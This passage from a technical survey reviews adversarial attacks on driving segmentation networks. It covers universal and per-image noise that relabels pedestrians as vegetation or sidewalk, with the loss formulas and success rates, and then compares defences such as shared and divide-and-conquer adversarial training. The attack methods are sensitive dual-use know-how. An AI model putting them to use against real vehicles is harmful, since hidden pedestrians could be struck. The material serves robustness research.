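The expression on the right is the squared distance between the two pixels, and "arg min" returns the background pixel that minimizes it. In the following grid, a pedestrian (P) two pixels wide stands on a sidewalk (S) in front of a hedge, which the network labels vegetation (V).

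| Row | Network's prediction | Attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V V V V V V | V V V V V V |
| 2 | V V P P V V | V V V V V V |
| 3 | V V P P V V | V V V V V V |
| 4 | V V P P V V | V V V V V V |
| 5 | S S P P S S | S S S S S S |
| 6 | S S S S S S | S S S S S S |

The person pixel in row 4, column 3 is at a squared distance of 1 from the vegetation pixel to its left and 1 + 1 = 2 from the nearest sidewalk pixel, diagonally below it, so its target is vegetation. The pixel below it, in row 5, is at a squared distance of 1 from sidewalk and 2 from vegetation, so its target is sidewalk. In the target map, the pedestrian is labeled vegetation down to the ankles and sidewalk at the feet. If she stood in front of a parked car, most of her would be labeled car.

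The rule makes the error hard to notice, because it leaves no gap in the map and replaces the person with a label that already occurs at that spot. At the roadside, this label is often a static class such as vegetation.

### One noise pattern from 1,700 images

The attacker now looks for a single pattern $\Xi$ that moves the network's output towards the "no pedestrians" target on as many images as possible. This involves two conflicting aims, hiding the people and keeping the rest of the map. Metzen and colleagues put a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 on the first aim and $1-\omega$ on the second:

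$$J^{\omega} = \frac{1}{|I|}\Big\{\omega \sum_{(i,j) \in I_o} J_{ij} + (1-\omega) \sum_{(i,j) \in I_{bg}} J_{ij}\Big\}$$

$J_{ij}$ is the cross-entropy between the network's output at one pixel and the target label there, and $|I|$ is the number of pixels. The weight $\omega$ has to be extreme because people cover so little of the image. The distant pedestrian described earlier fills 1,000 of 524,288 pixels, so with equal weights the background would count 523 times as much as she does. The researchers settled on $\omega = 0.9999$, which makes each person pixel count as much as 9,999 background pixels, so her 1,000 pixels outweigh the background by about 19 to 1.

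The attack also sets a pixel's loss to zero once the network predicts the target label there with a probability above 75%, so that the optimization concentrates on the remaining pixels.

The pattern starts at zero. In each round, the attacker adds it to all $m$ training images, computes the gradient of the loss for each image, averages the gradients, and moves every colour value of the pattern one level in the direction that lowers the average loss:

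$$\Xi^{(n+1)} = \text{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big\{\Xi^{(n)} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x J^{\omega}\big(x^{(k)} + \Xi^{(n)}\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

Clipping keeps every value of the pattern within the noise budget. Apart from the averaging and the weights, the method is the targeted version of the multi-step attack explained earlier. If the gradient at one colour value is 0.3 on one image and −0.1 on two others, the average is about 0.03. The attacker therefore lowers the value by one level, although raising it would have helped on two of the three images. Over many images, averaging selects noise that exploits what the images have in common.

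Metzen and colleagues ran 60 rounds over the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians, for a total of 102,000 image gradients. This is a modest amount of computation, and the attacker has to do it only once. The attacker doesn't need hand-drawn labels, so they could use any collection of street images.

A pattern the size of the whole image has 1.57 million adjustable values, enough to overfit the training images. To limit this, the researchers optimised a 512×512-pixel tile and used it twice, side by side. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels on new images but damaged more of the background segmentation. Using more training images also helped. On the training images, the pattern hid nearly 100% of the pedestrian pixels at the standard budget, whatever the tile size or number of images.

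### How many pedestrian pixels disappeared

The table gives the results at each noise budget. "Hidden" is the share of pixels labelled "person" on the clean image that were given a different label after the attack. "Preserved" is the share of all other pixels that kept their original label.

| Noise budget (levels out of 255) | Hidden, training images | Preserved, training images | Hidden, new images | Preserved, new images |
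|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 93% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 87% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 89% | 93% | 87% |

A perturbation limit of 5/255, well below the 8/255 used in most later studies, was enough to erase four fifths of the pedestrian pixels from the segmentation maps of images the attacker had never used. Doubling the limit from 10/255 to 20/255 erased almost no more on new images, because the remaining failures came from the attacker's limited set of training images rather than from the size of the perturbation.

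The choice of $\omega$ mattered as much as the budget. With a budget of 10 levels and equal weights, the noise hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background. With weights of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, it hid 70%, 83% and 88% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 94%, 91% and 89% of the background.

The attack was therefore easier to notice than its design suggests. If 14% of the background changes its label, about 70,000 pixels in every image are wrong. Metzen and colleagues concede that the resulting maps look patchy and would probably look suspicious to anyone who examined them closely. Software that compares successive label maps might also detect the attack.

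The percentages are also of pixels, not people. The 8% of pedestrian pixels that survive could be scattered thinly over everyone in the picture, and driving software might discard them as noise. They could also belong to a few pedestrians who remain completely visible, for whom the car could still brake. The attack hid only the class "person" and treated riders and bicycles as part of the background to be preserved.

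To test how far the noise depends on the dataset, they added it unchanged to images from CamVid, an older collection of labelled driving scenes. It still hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. They tested transfer to another network only with the fixed-scene noise. Added to the input of PSPNet, a more accurate network, it cut the mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but PSPNet's output overlapped the intended Mönchengladbach map by only 9.5%. The noise ruined the output without producing the intended scene, so an attacker could not rely on this method to hide pedestrians from an unknown network while leaving the rest of its output intact.

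### Noise computed for each image

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), a short earlier paper by the same four researchers, introduced the "no pedestrians" target. They attacked a weaker version of FCN-8s, with an IoU of 55.5%. They computed separate noise for each validation image in about a dozen steps, changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels. The noise hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background.

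In a further test they kept only the noise that lay on the pedestrians themselves and deleted the rest. Most person pixels still disappeared at larger budgets, but fewer did at small ones. The noise on the people thus causes much of the effect, but the noise around them contributes when the budget is small.

Noise made for one image preserves the background much better than universal noise. When Metzen and colleagues ran both kinds on the same network, the image-specific noise hid pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly. But it is slow to make, because the attacker must pass every frame forward and backward through the network many times before the car processes it. With universal noise, the attacker only adds the same numbers to each frame, which makes it easier to keep a pedestrian hidden long enough to defeat the tracking software.

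### Changing the road to relabel what stands on it

In the attacks so far, the noise covers the pedestrians as well as their surroundings. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, asked whether an attacker can relabel moving objects without touching their pixels. They allowed noise only on static classes such as road, building and vegetation, and aimed to give every pixel of a person, rider or vehicle the label of the nearest static class:

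$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(y^{t}_j, f(X + M \odot \delta)_j\big) + \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y^{\text{pred}}_j, f(X + M \odot \delta)_j\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere, so the product $M \odot \delta$ limits the noise $\delta$ to the permitted pixels. $F$ marks the pixels to be relabelled, $y^t$ is their target label, and $y^{\text{pred}}$ is the original prediction. The attack is indirect when $M$ and $F$ do not overlap.

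The attack works because modern segmentation networks use context. FCN, the oldest design in the study, labels a pixel mainly from the area around it. PSPNet also combines features from the whole image, and PSANet and DANet learn which distant parts of the scene matter for each pixel. Context helps the networks recognise, for instance, that a grey patch between two kerbs is road, but it also lets noise on the road affect how they label a pedestrian.

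The table shows the share of moving-object pixels that took the target label. In the middle column, the noise could cover all static regions but could change each colour value by at most about 2.5 levels. In the last column, the noise had to stay at least 100 pixels away from every moving object.

| Network | mIoU on clean images | Relabelled, noise on all static regions | Relabelled, noise at least 100 pixels away |
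|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66% | 29% | 0% |
| DRN | 64% | 56% | 3% |
| DANet | 67% | 79% | 43% |
| PSANet | 72% | 85% | 65% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 85% | 60% |

The middle column is more worrying because its noise budget is less than a third of the usual 8/255. Almost all other pixels kept their labels. The results at a distance required much stronger noise, 64 to 112 levels, which anyone looking at the image would see.

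In Nakka and Salzmann's results, vulnerability to indirect attacks tracks a network's use of context more closely than its accuracy, although they conclude that more accurate networks are more vulnerable. DRN scored slightly lower than FCN on clean images but was about twice as vulnerable. U-Net reached an mIoU of only 33.7%, yet the attack relabelled 76% of the pixels of moving objects at the same small budget.

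They also let the attack choose the most effective rectangles of 120×60 pixels. When it changed only 5% of the static area, 44% of moving-object pixels took the target label in PSANet, 21% in PSPNet and 1% in FCN. They infer that a small sticker on a building could make cars and pedestrians disappear from the segmentation map, but they altered only digital images. Printed patches pose further problems, such as changes in viewing angle and light.

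The tests reveal little about pedestrians in particular. Nakka and Salzmann chose 150 validation images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the picture, and they reported one score for all moving classes combined. Of these images, 115 contain persons and 88 contain bicycles, but cars and other vehicles probably dominate the score. They left out images with only small moving objects because such objects lie so close to their surroundings that even a network with a narrow view uses the surrounding pixels. This suggests that small figures are easier targets.

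### What the attacker needs

All of these attacks assume digital access to the camera image, so, as Metzen and colleagues acknowledge, their method does not directly allow an attack in the physical world. They added the noise to images already reduced to 1024×512 pixels, so a real attacker would need access at the corresponding point in the car's software. Someone with that access could also do other damage, such as replacing the label map itself, although tiny changes to the image would be harder to find afterwards.

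The attacks are also white-box, so the attacker needs the network's weights, though for universal noise only while preparing it. The need for training images is a smaller obstacle, since Yan and Yin list later methods that compute universal noise without any training data, though not specifically for removing pedestrians.

*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that noise made for one image fails on images from other angles or in other light. This is true of noise like that of Fischer and colleagues. The universal pattern works on new scenes by design, but it still has to cover the whole camera image, which a printed object in the street cannot do.

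### Newer networks

The main 2017 results come from networks that were then one or two years old, and later work has only partly repeated them on newer designs. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) trained a second network to produce the noise. It takes a camera image and returns noise made for that image in a single pass, which brings its speed closer to that of a universal pattern. The attack hid both persons and riders, which covers cyclists at least in part, and gave each erased pixel the class that the segmentation network had ranked second most likely there.

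At a budget of 10 levels, this attack relabelled 74.7% of the target pixels of FCN-8s on Cityscapes and preserved the labels of 91.4% of the others. On the driving datasets BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, it relabelled 66.6% and 68.4% and preserved about 97% and 96%. A much larger noise generator, about twice the size of the attacked network, relabelled over 96% on Cityscapes. Against two versions of DeepLabv3+, a newer design, the success rates were 84% and 90%. Noise from a generator trained against one version worked about as well on the other, but the two versions share most of their design.

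Maag and colleagues ran the 2017 attacks on five networks with clean mIoU scores between 77% and 82%. Three were convolutional networks, which start by combining information from small neighbourhoods of the image, and two, SETR and SegFormer, were transformers, which relate all parts of the image to one another from the start. All five were vulnerable, but the transformers were often less so, and SegFormer tended to hold up best. This does not fit a simple rule that using more context makes a network more vulnerable, though these attacks added noise to the whole image, not only to distant regions.

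Their measure is the share of wrongly labelled pixels in the whole image, which has the same weakness as pixel accuracy. The study therefore shows that newer networks remain vulnerable to attack, but not what share of pedestrians disappears.

Maag and colleagues trained simple detectors to spot such attacks from the network's uncertainty, which is often higher in the attacked regions. For attacks that delete a class, the detectors for DeepLabv3+ had an AuROC between 80 and 100, where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of clean and attacked images. Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the detector. An attacker who did could add it to the loss and look for noise that removes pedestrians while keeping the network's uncertainty normal.

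Some newer driving systems have no separate label map to erase pedestrians from. *UniAda* (2026) applies universal noise to networks that compute a steering angle directly from the camera image. In one illustrated attack, barely visible noise changes the predicted angle from 0.1° to 21°. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that no earlier work had tested universal attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together.

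## Training against one noise pattern that fits every image

Adversarial training can also target universal noise specifically. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) did this for a Cityscapes network in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. All three had worked on the 2017 attacks (those papers list Mummadi as Kumar), and they name the hidden pedestrians as a reason for seeking a defence. To their knowledge, nobody had applied adversarial training to semantic segmentation before.

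After the training, universal noise had to be more than five times stronger to make the network output a false street scene, and noise that strong was plainly visible. Noise computed for a single image could still produce the false scene with pixel changes of about six levels.

### One perturbation per group of images

Universal and image-specific attacks differ in the order of two operations, averaging over images and choosing the worst noise:

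$$\rho_{uni} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \qquad\qquad \rho_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The risk $\rho$ is the average loss that an attacker can cause. In $\rho_{uni}$ the attacker picks one pattern $\delta$ for all images, and in $\rho_{adv}$ they pick a new one for each image. $\rho_{adv}$ is always at least as large as $\rho_{uni}$, because an attacker who can pick a new pattern for each image can also pick the same one every time. Standard adversarial training therefore lowers an upper bound on $\rho_{uni}$ by lowering $\rho_{adv}$. But this bound can be far too high, and the network then performs worse on clean images in order to resist attacks that no universal pattern could carry out.

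Training on $\rho_{uni}$ would require a new universal pattern for every weight update, which is far too slow because a good pattern takes many images to compute. Earlier defences trained networks on a stock of patterns prepared in advance, but Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the networks merely adapted to those patterns.

Their own method is a compromise. Developers divide each training batch into groups of $s$ images, which the paper calls heaps, and compute one perturbation per group, averaging the images' gradients at every attack step as in a universal attack. They then add the finished noise to all images in the group and train on the result. The objective combines attacked and clean images:

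$$\min_{\theta}\; \sigma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)\Big] + (1-\sigma)\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The first expectation is over groups and the second is over single clean images. The weight $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked images count.

Larger groups weaken the attack, because the same noise is added to every image in a group. Suppose that raising one colour value by one level increases the loss by 0.03 on one image and reduces it by 0.01 on another. If the noise can change each value by up to eight levels, an attacker using separate noise raises the value in the first image and lowers it in the second, which increases the loss by 0.24 and 0.08, an average of 0.16. With shared noise, the best option is to raise it in both, which adds 0.24 to one loss and takes 0.08 off the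 other, an average increase of 0.08. A group of one is standard adversarial training. As groups grow, the attack approaches a true universal attack, although noise fitted to a handful of images would rarely work well on new ones.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so when several images share one noise pattern, a very high loss on one image can outweigh the losses on the rest. Noise that raises the loss to 10 on one image and leaves it at 0.1 on four others gives an average loss of 2.1. Noise that raises the loss to 1.7 on all five gives a lower average, although it may fool the network on every image. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss at $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6, so that the attacker gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 20%.

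The method takes no more computation than standard adversarial training, since developers need the gradient for each image anyway. On CIFAR10, one pass over the training data took 189 seconds with either method, compared with 3,118 and 3,840 seconds for two earlier defences.

### Trading clean accuracy for robustness

Mummadi and colleagues explored the trade-off mainly on image classifiers, which are quicker to train. The table shows some of their CIFAR10 results with $\sigma = 0.3$. The last column gives the size of the smallest universal noise they found that made the network misclassify 75% of the images.

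| Group size | Training budget (levels) | Accuracy on clean images | Universal noise needed (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversarial training | none | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 84.0% | 40.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 90.8% | 34.1 |
| 64 | 8 | 92.5% | 27.9 |
| 64 | 14 | 90.9% | 39.1 |

At a fixed budget, larger groups reduce clean accuracy less but also give less protection. The developer can raise the budget to regain protection. Groups of 64 with a budget of 14 levels gave almost the same protection as standard training with 8 levels, and the network classified about seven percentage points more of the clean images correctly.

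The advantage was smaller on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A network trained with groups of 32 reached 72.7% accuracy and withstood universal noise up to 25.6 levels, compared with 71.8% and 23.9 levels for one trained with separate noise. Adversarial training of either kind provided most of the protection, since the undefended network failed at 8.4 levels.

### The Cityscapes experiment

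For segmentation, Mummadi and colleagues trained an FCN-8 network on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, reduced to 1024×512 pixels. It reached an mIoU of 49.3% on the 500 validation images. They attribute the low score to the reduced images, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the FCN-8s network in the 2017 study reached 64.8% at the same size.

They then trained this network further on attacked images, for 20 passes over the data. They accepted a drop in clean mIoU to roughly 45% and looked for settings of each method that gave that result. These were a budget of 8 levels and $\sigma = 0.5$ for standard adversarial training, and a budget of 30 levels and $\sigma = 0.7$ for shared adversarial training. The shared method's group size and batch size were both five, so each batch had a single noise pattern. Both methods used five steps of untargeted PGD with a step size of 0.4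 times the budget, or 12 levels in the shared case.

To test the networks, they reused the Mönchengladbach scene from 2017 as the target. They counted an attack as successful if more than 95% of the pixels, on average, matched that scene, and searched for the smallest noise budget that succeeded. They also ran untargeted attacks and attacks with noise made for a single image.

| Smallest noise found (levels out of 255) | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
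|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, fixed street scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, any wrong labels | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Made for one image, fixed street scene | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

The "about 3" follows from the reported fourfold increase in this figure under standard training. The undefended network's figure of 19.9 levels for universal noise agrees with the 2017 study.

Shared training multiplied the universal noise needed for a successful attack by 5.6, and standard training multiplied it by about 3. This difference is much larger than the one for the image classifiers, but it comes from only one trained network per method.

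The training lowered clean mIoU by about four points, a large enough drop that accuracy on one class could have collapsed. The paper gives no per-class scores, so the effect on "person", "rider" and "bicycle" is unknown.

### When the noise becomes visible

Noise of 111.7 levels can move a mid-grey value of 128 anywhere between 16 and 240. In the published pictures, the noise that defeats the network trained with shared noise shows patterns of the target scene and dominates the original photograph. The 2017 noise contained only a faint outline of the target. The attacker now has to make the false street strong enough for a person to see it over the real one.

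Visible noise matters most where someone watches the camera picture, such as a security guard in a shop. Nobody watches the frames in a self-driving car, so visible noise would expose the attacker only if software checked for it or investigators kept the images. That check should be easy to write, because a strong pattern that stays the same while the street changes will show up in the average of many frames.

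Mummadi and colleagues cite earlier work on a physical attack in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens added nearly the same pattern to every picture. A sticker that had to change pixel values by 50 or 100 levels would be harder to make and easier to notice.

### The pedestrians were missing from the test

The results do not show that the hardened network still detects pedestrians under attack. Mummadi and colleagues did not test the "no pedestrians" target, although their co-author Metzen had helped devise it and their paper opens with the danger to emergency braking. They tested only the fixed-scene target and the untargeted attack, and in both they required 95% of the pixels to be misclassified.

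An attacker needs far fewer wrong pixels to erase one distant pedestrian than to impose a whole false scene. On the undefended network of 2017, universal noise of 5 levels hid most pedestrian pixels, a quarter of what a whole false scene required. If shared training had raised this threshold by the same factor of 5.6, the attacker would need about 28 levels, which would still be easy to see. But there is little reason to assume the same factor, because the training loss gives so little weight to people who appear small in the image. Halmosi and colleagues later re-tested other hardened networks and found that small objects are often easier to attack even where large ones are robust.

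Attacks with these two targets may also exploit different weaknesses. To impose a fixed scene, the attacker can draw buildings where the target has buildings. An attacker who wants to hide pedestrians wherever they stand can't draw a hedge over each of them, because the pattern has to leave the rest of the map unchanged. Training a network to ignore faint drawings of streets might therefore protect less against the attack that hides pedestrians.

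### How hard the attackers tried

The evaluation was careful for its time. Mummadi and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the weights and 200 steps of PGD at each noise budget, compared with five steps in training. They narrowed the budget over ten rounds, halving the range each time. They also call their figures upper bounds.

The CIFAR10 results suggest that better attacks exist, because they vary irregularly with the training budget. With separate noise and $\sigma = 0.5$, the universal noise needed was 55.8 levels after training with a budget of 18, 93.3 after 22 and 63.8 after 26. Training runs vary, but differences this large may also mean that the search sometimes missed a much smaller pattern. On Cityscapes, the finished noise was tested on only 16 images.

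Attackers have also improved their methods. *PB-UAP* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) computes universal noise that, besides raising the cross-entropy, is meant to push the features in the network's last layer away from their values on the clean image and to alter the coarse, smooth parts of the picture, where neighbouring pixels of an object resemble one another. On Cityscapes, 10 levels of this noise cut the mIoU of six undefended networks from 56–65% to 3–9%.

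On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, an older universal attack based on PGD cut a PSPNet's mIoU from 66.7% to 45.4%, and the new attack cut it to 10.5% at the same budget. Mummadi and colleagues also used PGD with an averaged loss, so their 47.8 levels for untargeted noise could be well above what a modern attacker would need. Song and colleagues attacked no hardened network, so the size of the difference is unknown.

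### Noise made for one image

Protection against universal noise carried over poorly to noise made for a single image. Against such noise, the network from shared training failed at 5.9 levels and the one from standard training at 11. An attacker could therefore replace the whole street scene predicted by the shared-training network while staying below the usual budget of 8 levels. The undefended network failed at even less noise, so shared training did help, but about half as much as standard training at the same clean score.

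This agrees with the mathematics, since lowering $\rho_{adv}$ also limits $\rho_{uni}$, but lowering $\rho_{uni}$ puts no limit on $\rho_{adv}$. Mummadi and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they illustrate with one image. An attacker who knows which image they are attacking can add structure from the target scene, such as foliage, and can also weaken existing structure, such as the edges of window sills. Universal noise can't weaken existing structure, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will be, and noise shared by five images can weaken it only a little. The network therefore learns to resist added structure but remains vulnerable when existing structure is weakened.

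Other networks also show that a model can resist noise made for each image better than another model does, yet resist universal noise worse, though the evidence is thin. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) combined a network trained on city streets with one trained on highways, using a small network to weigh their outputs. With noise of about 13 levels made for each image, their most robust combination kept an mIoU of 2.8%, against 1.0% for a single network. With universal noise, the combination kept 1.1%, against 3.6% for the single network. All four scores are too low to be useful for driving, and none of these networks had adversarial training.

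The weakness matters because universal noise has lost some of its speed advantage. An attacker with the same access to the camera software could use a fast noise generator like that of Chen and colleagues instead of the kind of noise that shared training resists best.

### No repeat of the test

Nobody seems to have repeated the Cityscapes test with either a stronger universal attack or the "no pedestrians" target. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, used universal noise against ICNet, a fast segmentation network, on Cityscapes, but the defences they show clean up the image before the network processes it. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) addresses the problem of computing a new universal pattern for every weight update. It keeps a set of stored patches and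 improves them alongside the weights, so that each training attack has a good starting point. It compares training methods against full-image universal noise only on image classification.

The most recent attack targets SAM3, a general-purpose network that segments whatever concept the user asks for. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that combining several prompts, retraining the network's final part and smoothing its output over time did not restore robust segmentation without drawbacks.

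## Training on half clean and half attacked images

Shared adversarial training left a Cityscapes network vulnerable to noise made for a single image. Xu and colleagues trained against that kind of noise directly, and their method became the baseline for later work. Other researchers kept the method but replaced its training attack with stronger ones: SegPGD in 2022, RP-PGD in 2025 and EroSeg in January 2026. Each group reported higher scores than the one before, but the ranking depends heavily on which attack is used for testing.

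### Three attack steps on half of the batch

Training on attacked images makes it harder for a network to learn clean ones. Mądry and colleagues accepted this and trained on attacked images alone. Xu and colleagues mix the two in equal parts, as earlier researchers had done to extend adversarial training to large image classifiers. In each batch of $m$ images, the developer leaves half clean, attacks the other half and lowers the average loss:

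$$L = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m/2+1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i^{adv}), y_i\big)\Big)$$

The attack is the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD but starts from the clean image instead of a random point. It takes three steps of 2.55 levels within a budget of 7.65 levels. The steps add up to exactly the budget, so a colour value of 120 reaches its upper limit of 127.65 only if the gradient is positive at every step. If the gradient turns negative at the third and last step, the value ends at 122.55. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' seven steps of two levels can move a value across 14 of the 16 levels in its permitted range.

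Attacking only half of the images also saves computation. With a three-step attack, training takes about 2.5 times as much computation as normal training, compared with four times when every image is attacked.

### Separate branches for the pixels that flip

Xu and colleagues call this recipe standard adversarial training. Their method, dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy on clean images. It is based on the observation that an attack changes the predicted labels of only some pixels. If a pixel keeps its label, its clean and attacked versions produce similar outputs, and the network can learn both together. If the label flips, the outputs are very different, and one set of final layers cannot easily fit both.

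During training, the network therefore has three sets of final layers, or branches, which share the layers that extract features from the image:

- The main branch learns all pixels of attacked images, and those pixels of clean images that keep their label under attack.
- The auxiliary branch learns the pixels of clean images that flip.
- The mask branch predicts which pixels flip, and so decides which of the other two branches handles each pixel.

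The correct answers for the mask branch come from the network itself. The developer attacks every image in the batch, compares the label maps of the clean and attacked versions, and marks each pixel with 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For attacked images every mark is 0, since all their pixels belong in the main branch. If $p$ is the predicted mask, $o_n$ the output of the main branch and $o_a$ that of the auxiliary branch, the merged output is

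$$o = o_a \odot p + o_n \odot (1-p)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Suppose the network labels all 1,000 pixels of a pedestrian correctly on the clean image, and the attack turns 300 along her outline into vegetation. If the batch contains the clean version of this image, the 300 pixels go to the auxiliary branch and the other 700 to the main branch. If it contains the attacked version, all 1,000 go to the main branch.

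As training continues, pixels in the auxiliary branch become less sensitive to the attack, stop flipping, and move to the main branch. Xu and colleagues report that the share of flipping pixels approaches zero. The developer then deletes the auxiliary and mask branches, so the finished network is as small and fast as an ordinary one.

DDC-AT divides pixels by comparing the network's predictions with and without noise, and ignores the correct label. A pedestrian labeled as vegetation in both predictions therefore counts as stable. The loss still averages over pixels, so DDC-AT gives a small pedestrian or cyclist no more weight than standard adversarial training does.

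The table shows the mIoU of a PSPNet on Cityscapes. "Steps" are steps of BIM with the training budget.

| Training | Clean | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 26.2% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Standard adversarial training | 69.0% | 46.7% | 32.9% | 25.8% |
| DDC-AT | 71.7% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 28.7% |

Standard adversarial training accounts for 23.7 of the 26.6 points that DDC-AT gains under a six-step attack. DDC-AT also recovers about half of the accuracy on clean images that standard adversarial training loses. Results were almost the same for a second architecture, DeepLabv3, which scored 2.3% under the six-step attack without adversarial training, 26.2% with standard adversarial training and 29.0% with DDC-AT. Xu and colleagues trained each network twice, and the results varied between runs by less than these differences, though two runs are few.

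They also tried two other ways of dividing the pixels on PASCAL VOC. One sent flipping pixels from both clean and attacked images to the auxiliary branch. It scored lower than DDC-AT on PSPNet, but higher on DeepLabv3 under attacks of two steps (72.0% against 69.9%) and four steps (45.1% against 43.6%). Separating the pixels seems to help, but the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that DDC-AT's division is optimal.

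The near absence of flipping pixels late in training is also hard to reconcile with the test results, in which six attack steps on new images cut the network's mIoU by more than half. The network may have partly adapted to the short attack. Xu and colleagues tried 10 and 20 steps on PASCAL VOC and saw changes of at most 2.5 points from the six-step results. They concluded that longer attacks would find little more, but later tests with up to 100 steps contradicted this.

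An, Sevastopoulos and Makedon (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models*, trained on pairs of clean and attacked images and added a loss term that pulls the network's internal features for the two versions together. This is nearly the opposite of DDC-AT, which first keeps the differing pixels apart. Under attack, a SegFormer's mIoU was 78.7% without adversarial training, 83.5% with it, and 86.5% with the extra loss term. The task was much easier, since the network only had to find free floor space for an indoor robot, and the attack budget was 0.01, about a third of the usual one.

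### Learning depth, or letting three networks vote

Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), at the Technical University of Braunschweig, had already tried to harden driving networks without adversarial training. In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, they taught one network both to label pixels and to estimate how far away each pixel is. The depth task needs no labels. A helper network estimates how the camera moved between neighbouring video frames, and this motion and the predicted depth are used to project one frame onto the next. If the projection does not match the real frame, the depth or the motion must be wrong, and training corrects them.

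Both tasks share the layers that extract features, and the gradients of both reach those layers with a fixed weighting:

$$g_{total} = (1-\lambda)\, g_{depth} + \lambda\, g_{seg}$$

The developer discards the depth part after training. The method uses unlabelled video (28,937 training images from KITTI, compared with 2,975 from Cityscapes) and no attacked images. Klingner and colleagues report that the network withstood random noise, FGSM and PGD better than one trained on segmentation alone. They scored it mainly by the ratio of attacked to clean mIoU, which allows fair comparison between networks with different clean scores.

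A second approach from Braunschweig, developed jointly with Volkswagen, combines several networks. *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation* (Bär, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) pairs a teacher network whose weights stay fixed with student networks. Teacher-student setups usually transfer knowledge from a large network to a small one, but this one uses the extra networks for redundancy. One student keeps learning while the car drives, so an attacker who computed noise for its earlier weights faces different ones.

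Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks With a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution*, added a scheme that detects and corrects errors by majority vote among three networks. If noise makes the teacher label a pedestrian as vegetation but the other two networks still label her "person", the vote corrects the error. This works only while the networks make different mistakes, so Bär and colleagues trained the adapting student with a layer-by-layer loss called inverse feature matching. They reported that this student gained more than 20 points of mIoU on Cityscapes.

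Xu and colleagues compared these defences with DDC-AT on Cityscapes. The table gives the mIoU of PSPNet under white-box attacks.

| Defence | BIM, 2 steps | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 35.8% | 13.8% |
| Multi-task training (Klingner and colleagues) | 38.4% | 40.6% | 26.3% |
| Teacher-student networks, 2019 | 41.6% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Teacher-student networks, 2020 | 47.9% | 56.8% | 44.5% |
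| Standard adversarial training | 46.7% | 56.0% | 49.1% |
| DDC-AT | 50.2% | 57.2% | 50.8% |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's output. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises the size of the noise plus a term that shrinks as the attack succeeds. Xu and colleagues limited both to the same maximum noise as BIM.

The 2020 teacher-student networks match standard adversarial training in two of the three columns. They also beat DDC-AT by 50.3% to 47.8% in a test that used noise computed on another network to attack a DeepLabv3, although Xu and colleagues describe DDC-AT as better throughout. The comparison stops at two BIM steps. DDC-AT lost another 21.5 points over the next four steps, and Xu and colleagues do not report the other defences' losses.

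An attacker who can read the car's memory might also obtain the adapting student's current weights and compute noise against all three networks together. Xu and colleagues do not say whether their white-box attack did this. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation only once, in the data centre, while a voting system has to run three networks and update one of them in every car.

Multi-task training protects less. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *SegPGD* that the extra data improve robustness, but that a strong attack can still fool such a network completely.

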